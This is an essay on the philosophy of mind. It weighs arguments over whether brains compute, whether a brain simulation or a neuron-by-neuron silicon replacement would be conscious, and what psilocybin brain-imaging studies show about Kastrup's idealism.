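In the blog post *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette gives the example of a box of gas with a heater and a pressure sensor. The pressure is *P* = *nRT*/*V*, where *n* is the amount of gas, *R* a constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *V* the volume. If the heater doubles the temperature, the sensor shows double the pressure. The box gives the right values of a computable function, but it follows no algorithm, because it doesn't work through any steps. Brette also contrasts dominoes, which fall one after another rather like the steps of an algorithm, with a tent, which shifts as a whole when pushed. He thinks the brain is more like the tent, because its neurons act on one another continuously.

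Neuroscientists often say that the brain computes where a sound comes from. Brette points out that they might mean only that people can locate sounds, which nobody disputes. They might instead mean that the brain locates the sound through a series of elementary operations, or that it forms a representation of the location that can be correct or mistaken. Those last two claims are substantial, and he thinks they need evidence beyond the use of the word "computes".

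That demand is fair, but it doesn't count against using computation to study the brain. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, accepts computational models as legitimate science while doubting that neural systems literally compute. An astronomer can likewise calculate a planet's orbit without supposing that the planet computes it.

### Other defenders and critics

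The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had earlier defended the computer description in the New York Times article *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (Marcus, 2015). He says critics usually attack only the serial, stored-program machine, which loads a program and executes it step by step. He answers the objection that brains are parallel by saying that computers have become more parallel too, for instance with graphics processors. Critics also object that brains are analogue, but he replies that most early computers were too, and that nobody is sure whether the brain is analogue, digital or a mixture.

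Marcus suggests that a better comparison might be the field programmable gate array, a chip with many small blocks that engineers can configure separately for different tasks, such as arithmetic or looking things up in a table. He thinks the brain may have similar building blocks, not that it literally is such a chip. His replies work well against critics who are thinking of a desktop computer, but they don't answer Brette, because somebody has to configure a gate array. Marcus also calls the brain a machine that processes information "in lawful, systematic ways", but this doesn't establish that it runs algorithms, since, as Brette notes, the planets obey laws too.

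In *Why the brain is not a computer*, the experimental neuroscientist Francesco Battaglia opposes the metaphor on political as well as scientific grounds. He traces it to three ideas: that the brain handles information, an immaterial code that could exist in any material; that it draws statistical inferences from past experience; and that networks of simple units can carry out algorithms together. He argues that putting information above matter reinforces the ranking of mental over manual labour, and that a theory built on selected data can entrench prejudice. He adds that the economist Friedrich Hayek, an early proponent of self-organising networks, compared neurons to traders in a market.

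These connections don't show that the metaphor is false, because an idea can suit an economic system and still be true. Battaglia mentions technical objections but says he has no space to set them out. He argues that natural selection removes what can't survive and leaves many forms that work well enough, instead of finding the best solution as an engineer might. This supports Brette's claim that evolution doesn't program brains. Battaglia prefers to start from autopoiesis, the process by which a living system maintains the conditions for its own organisation, like a flame that could secure its own fuel and air. Autopoiesis is close to the metabolism that Kastrup treats as the sign of a subject, but Battaglia thinks physics can fully accommodate it.

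Researchers have not settled the dispute. In The Transmitter's early December panel, *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated whether to call brain activity "computation" at all.

### What the dispute means for Kastrup

Richards and Lillicrap support the claim that the brain computes, which Kastrup largely grants. If they are right, at least one kind of computer, the human brain, is accompanied by experience. That wouldn't show that brains have experience because they are computers, since human brains also share a typical weight and temperature. Richards and Lillicrap's definition of a computer concerns which functions a machine could compute, and a programmable water computer with enough valves would meet it as well as a brain does. The definition therefore gives no reason to expect a water computer to have experience,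 and it doesn't refute Kastrup.

Richards and Lillicrap's account undermines Kastrup's complaint that the likeness between brains and computers is vague and arbitrarily chosen. The similarity they describe is abstract but exact, and they choose it because it helps them study what brains can do. Kastrup can still deny that the similarity is evidence of experience.

Marcus's defence does little to weaken Kastrup's critique either. Kastrup does describe today's computers as "automata that mechanically follow a list of commands", which is the kind of machine Marcus says critics attack. But Kastrup's point about moving charges also applies to parallel and analogue chips. Marcus comes closer to the real disagreement when he suggests that emotions may be products of computation. He reasons that the amygdala, which helps regulate them, turns inputs into outputs much as the rest of the brain does.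 That might explain how fear changes a person's pulse and decisions, but not why fear feels like anything.

Brette's objection supports Kastrup much more strongly. If nobody can separate a program from the rest of the brain, there is little reason to think that the mind is software. Brette bases this objection on facts about synapses, development and evolution that a physicalist can accept. A physicalist can therefore agree with Kastrup that the mind is not a program without accepting his idealism.

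The objection also weakens one common argument for conscious software. People reason that brains have experience because they run the right programs, so a machine running the same programs should have it too. If brains don't run programs, they aren't an example of a program producing experience. But this doesn't show that software can't have experience. A computer can calculate a neuron's changing voltage in small steps, even though the neuron takes no such steps. A computational functionalist may hold that a complete simulation of this kind would preserve everything that matters for experience.

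Brette offers no support for the rest of Kastrup's view. In his summary of the book *The brain, in theory*, he treats cognition as a biological phenomenon and describes the brain as a "self-organized, developing community of living entities". Someone could accept all of this and still believe that living brains produce experience, which Kastrup denies.

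## Whether a simulated brain would have experience

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks a detailed simulation of someone's brain would have experiences, as the original does. SelfAwarePatterns' *The challenges of copying a mind* (2016) quotes his Atlantic article at length, including the claim that "in every theory grounded in neuroscience, a computer-simulated brain would be conscious". A scan for this purpose would have to record the type of each neuron and synapse, how large and active each synapse is, and how quickly neurotransmitters form and return to the cell, but not individual atoms. Graziano suspects the technology is centuries away.

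Graziano's confidence fits his own account of experience. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) base this account on attention, the competition among signals for the brain's limited resources. They propose that the brain controls attention better with a simplified model of it, like the model it has of the body. The model leaves out the physical details and leads the brain to conclude that it has subjective experience. A simulated brain would contain the same model and reach the same conclusion. In a 2019 interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Graziano added that the model explains why people find it hard to believe that consciousness is like a computer subroutine.

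This is a good explanation of why a simulated brain would insist that it was conscious. Kastrup can accept all of it and still ask whether the machine would experience anything. Graziano is also wrong about "every theory", since some neuroscientists have theories on which a simulation would feel nothing.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Another argument for Graziano's conclusion doesn't depend on his theory. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Consciousness and the Self* introduces it with an artificial retina. If a small camera and some microprocessors send the optic nerve the same signals a retina would, the person can still see, so perhaps engineers could replace the rest of the brain in the same way. But a retina supplies the brain with signals, and replacing it may not affect whatever experience depends on. SelfAwarePatterns imagines replacing V1, the first visual area of the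 cortex, with a computer unit. The person would still describe the scene correctly, but it is less obvious that seeing would feel the same.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain, in enough detail to determine its behaviour, has the same experiences. He defines functional organisation by a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on inputs.

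He starts by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of his brain, called Robot, has no experience. He then imagines a surgeon replacing one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. The surgeon replaces the neuron next to it, connects the two chips directly, and continues until only chips remain. The patient's behaviour therefore never changes, yet he had experiences at the beginning and, by assumption, has none at the end.

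If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would switch it off, and Chalmers knows of no law of nature with such a sudden break. If it faded, a person halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he feels. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains about noise that he hears as a distant rumble. Chalmers finds this so unlikely that he concludes that experience neither vanishes nor fades, and that Robot is conscious.

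John Searle had suggested that such a patient might notice the change and want to cry out that he was going blind, while hearing his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't believe that the chips think.

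Bekkers and Ciaunica answer the argument on behalf of idealists, drawing on Kastrup. They say that a chip can do a neuron's job without being part of a living subject, so each replacement removes some of the patient's experience. His thoughts might come to feel mechanical or foreign until nothing was left. This is close to Searle's suggestion, and Chalmers's reply applies to it too. An idealist would do better to accept that Joe is mistaken about his experience, which is strange but not contradictory.

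The case raises a further problem for Kastrup. Chalmers imagines the chips controlling a body, and if that body is the patient's own, its heart still beats and its gut still works. Kastrup counts an amoeba as a subject because it metabolises, so he seems committed to saying that the patient has some inner life even after the last neuron has been replaced. To deny this, he would have to say which metabolism matters.

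A physicalist who doubts that computation is enough for experience has other replies. In a post carried by downes.ca (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people who doubt silicon consciousness have no reason to trust the introspection of someone who is partly silicon, such as Joe, because the chips guarantee that he will say "bright red" whatever he feels. Chalmers could answer that, as a general rule, rational beings judge their own experiences more or less correctly, but all the evidence for that rule comes from beings with ordinary brains.

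In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen assumes that the line between having and lacking experience is vague, and that conscious brain activity is holistic, so it can't be divided neuron by neuron. If both assumptions hold, there may be no stage at which Joe definitely has experiences and is badly wrong about them.

The physicalist can also deny that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers says his principle would still hold, since it concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation. That is true, but the principle would not help Graziano if no silicon machine could have that organisation.

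Engineers could in principle find out whether a chip can stand in for a neuron. But replacing a patient's neurons with chips wouldn't show whether experience survives, because on any of these views the patient would report no change. Finding that out would take a theory of experience that has passed tests on ordinary people and has clear implications for machines.

### Koch and causal power

Christof Koch, a computational neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, thinks integrated information theory could be that theory. In Scientific American's *What Does It ‘Feel’ Like to Be a Chatbot?* (2025), he explains that it starts from five properties that any experience must have and derives what a physical system needs to have them. On this theory, the system needs causal power over itself, which is the extent to which its past fixes its present state and its present state fixes its future. It must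 also be integrated, so that it does more as a whole than its parts would do separately.

In integrated information theory, two switches that each keep their own setting from one moment to the next are separate systems, and their integrated information is zero, because cutting every connection between them would change nothing. If each switch instead copies the other's last setting, a cut would change what happens next, so the pair has some integrated information. On this theory, a system is conscious if it has more integrated information than any overlapping system, and its causal structure is identical to what the experience feels like.

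A computer scores low on this measure whatever program it runs. Koch points out that a transistor's output goes to a handful of other transistors, while a neuron in the cortex connects to tens of thousands of others. He therefore expects today's computers to feel nothing even when they can do everything people do. But he thinks a neuromorphic computer, one whose circuits are physically built like a brain, could be as conscious as a person.

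Koch can therefore agree with Chalmers about chips wired together exactly as the neurons were. They disagree about an extension of the argument, in which Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons and then taking over one another's tasks, until a single clerk does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. Chalmers thinks the experience would survive, but on Koch's theory it wouldn't, because the brain's physical connections would be gone. An ordinary computer simulating a brain is much like that clerk, since it calculates each neuron's next state from numbers in its memory. But if Koch is right, there should be someone like Joe at some stage between the crowd and the clerk, so Koch too has to accept that a rational being could be wrong about its own experience.

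Koch also says that an astrophysicist who simulates a black hole doesn't get sucked into the laptop. This analogy has the same weakness as Kastrup's simulated kidney, so Koch's argument from the theory is stronger.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In 2023 its supporters tested it against Dehaene's global workspace theory, which implies that a suitably programmed computer could have experience. Neither theory won, and Koch lost a bet he had made with Chalmers 25 years earlier that scientists would clearly identify the neural basis of consciousness by then. More tests like this are the best hope of settling whether computation is enough for experience. Computational functionalists need them too, because they must explain why only some levels of the brain's computation come with experience, a problem raised in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025).

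### Whether experience needs life

Seth thinks that experience depends on being alive. In his view, brains have experience because they belong to organisms that must keep regulating themselves or die. He is a physicalist, and Gardels, in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, calls him a leading proponent of the materialist theory of consciousness. In his 2026 essay, Seth warns that people who give rights to machines that merely seem conscious may be unable to switch them off, while people who treat such machines callously may brutalise their own minds.

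Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025), in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, accept that brains compute but argue that they don't do it the way digital computers do. A programmer can copy software to another computer because it is separate from the hardware. Milinkovic and Aru think a brain's computation can't be separated from its material in this way, because processes in molecules, cells and whole networks depend on one another and metabolism shapes them all. They call their position biological computationalism. If they are right, a simulation that reproduces only the signals between neurons leaves out part of the computation.

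Bekkers and Ciaunica reach a similar verdict on present AI through a view they call biological idealism. Kastrup begins with a universal consciousness and asks how it divides, whereas they begin with a single living self and work outwards. They also think his argument leaves other kinds of subject possible, because he infers only from known cases that subjects look like living things. They try to rule out this possibility with their argument about self-renewing boundaries, and add that a subject must have grown through a history of bodily vulnerability.

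A physicalist and an idealist can both doubt that a chatbot feels anything, so their agreement is not evidence for either metaphysics. Seth thinks life helps to produce experience, whereas Bekkers and Ciaunica think life is what a separate subject looks like from outside.

They also allow that other kinds of machine might be conscious. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that Seth allows for conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". Milinkovic and Aru would look for a new kind of computing material, in which the processing can't be separated from the physical process. Bekkers and Ciaunica put the chance that AI is conscious at about zero, but they would accept a machine as conscious, even if it weren't carbon-based, if it organised, built and maintained itself. They describe this as a new origin of life in a different medium. None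 of them would accept a brain simulation on ordinary hardware as conscious, however accurate it was.

Bekkers and Ciaunica's confidence comes partly from how they define "consciousness". They distinguish what an experience feels like from the more basic condition of being a living body that undergoes things. Someone whose toe is amputated under anaesthetic feels nothing but still undergoes the loss. Bekkers and Ciaunica reserve the word "consciousness" for the basic condition, and say that if a machine had feelings without it, people would need another word for those feelings. This definition doesn't settle whether a machine could have feelings, which is what Graziano and Kastrup disagree about.

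Anaesthesia also shows that being alive isn't enough for experience in the ordinary sense, because an anaesthetised patient's metabolism continues. It is harder to establish whether life is necessary. Researchers could try to alter one bodily process while leaving the signals between neurons unchanged, and see whether people's experience changes. If it did, that would be good evidence that the process matters. It wouldn't show that no lifeless thing can have experience, because that would require an independent way of detecting experience in lifeless things, which nobody has.

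### What the psilocybin scans can decide

Kastrup's more basic disagreement with Seth and Koch is that they think physical systems produce or constitute experience, while he thinks brain activity is only the appearance of experience. He often cites a 2012 study by Robin Carhart-Harris, David Nutt and colleagues of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. *The entropic brain* (2014) reports that six minutes into an 18-minute scan, 15 healthy volunteers received a one-minute infusion of either 2 mg of psilocybin or a placebo. The scanner measured blood flow, which usually rises where neurons are more active. After psilocybin, blood flow fell in several regions, including the thalamus, and did not rise in any.

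The team then scanned another 15 people with a method that tracks blood oxygen, and again found only decreases in brain activity. All 30 were experienced users of hallucinogens, according to Scientific American's *Do Psychedelics Expand the Mind by Reducing Brain Activity?*. The more activity fell in one region at the front of the brain, the more intense the effects were.

In *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, Kastrup uses these results against physicalism. He had set out the reasoning in a 2012 exchange with the neurologist Steven Novella. In *Novella's reply, part 3*, he argues that if experience is a physiological process, every quality of an experience must correspond to something measurable in that process. A richer experience should therefore come with more of something measurable in the brain.

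In *What Is Consciousness?*, Novella, like Nutt, suggests that the drug stops some brain regions from restraining others. Kastrup had objected that the released regions should then be more active. Novella replies that their activity may stay the same while the regions that normally check their output against reality become less active. Kastrup objects that the brain would then have to produce elaborate fantasies all the time, with no obvious evolutionary benefit. Novella thinks something like this does happen, since people are aware of very little of what their brains do. That is plausible, but the scans don't show it. In *David Nutt*, his reply to Kastrup, Nutt concedes that more complex brain waves probably don't directly explain the whole range of psychedelic experience.

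The decrease is less certain than Kastrup suggests. Novella points out that earlier studies using PET, another kind of scan, found increases. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (2018) places these increases in the frontal cortex, the medial temporal lobes and the amygdala, and suggests that the results differ because PET measures activity over much longer periods.

Blood flow may also be the wrong thing to measure. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields of active neurons directly. *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes an MEG study of 15 men in which the drug weakened rhythms across much of the cortex. Kastrup counts such results as further reductions in activity. But rhythms also weaken when neurons become less synchronized, even if they stay just as active, in the same way that a crowd's loud beats disappear when people who were clapping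 in time start clapping at random.

In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues found that MEG signals were more diverse when people were on psilocybin, LSD or ketamine than when they were on a placebo. A signal's diversity is roughly how hard it is to compress. The string 010101010101, for example, compresses better than an irregular string because it is "01" repeated six times.

In *Magic mushrooms and brain activity revisited*, published in Reality Sandwich, Kastrup responded to an earlier finding of this type. He argues that more variation across a large area doesn't mean the area holds more information, because different neurons can fire at each moment while the total stays steady. He adds that a more active region is likely to hold more information unless more than half of the neurons are firing.

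He is right about the steady total, but the same point undermines his use of blood flow, which is also a total. Suppose that each of 100 neurons fires with probability *p* at any moment. One neuron's state then carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information, or about 0.47 bits if *p* is 0.1. If all 100 fire in step, one neuron's state reveals the rest, so the whole group also carries only 0.47 bits. If activity halves, to *p* = 0.05, but the neurons now fire independently, the group carries about 29 bits, roughly sixty times as much. Nobody has shown that psilocybin does this to real neurons, but the example shows that less activity needn't mean less information.

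A physicalist theory can also reject Kastrup's link between the richness of experience and the amount of brain activity. *Restructuring consciousness* (2015) notes that in integrated information theory a silent neuron can be as informative as a firing one. An experience would still correspond to something measurable in the brain, as Kastrup requires, but not to the amount of activity.

Some of the researchers he cites think the whole argument is misplaced. In *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*, a reply to Kastrup and his co-author Edward Kelly in Scientific American, they call studies that relate experience to brain states "entirely irrelevant" to the metaphysical question. Bekkers and Ciaunica agree in principle. They compare physicalism and idealism to two programs that produce the same output on a screen, so nobody can tell from the screen which one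 is running. Yet they contradict this elsewhere in the same paper when they say that the psilocybin study directly challenges the idea that the brain's metabolism generates consciousness.

If the data fit both views, people may prefer the simpler one, but they disagree about which is simpler. In an earlier post on his blog, The NESS (2012), Novella says that stimulating the brain changes the mind and that nothing seems to come from outside the brain, so he uses Occam's razor to reject any consciousness beyond it. Bekkers and Ciaunica apply the razor to matter instead, arguing that everyone knows experience directly and only infers a world independent of mind.

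Kastrup offers Novella a possible test: his view predicts states of mind that match no state of the brain, which physicalism rules out. Novella answers that imperfect matches are a weak prediction, because scanners are crude and will always miss something. Kastrup's examples are near-death experiences, but people report these after they recover, and Novella points out that the memories may have formed later. A vivid experience that researchers could reliably date to a time when the brain was inactive would be strong evidence against physicalism. If they never find one, Kastrup can still keep his view by saying that the brain is a complete image of the mind.
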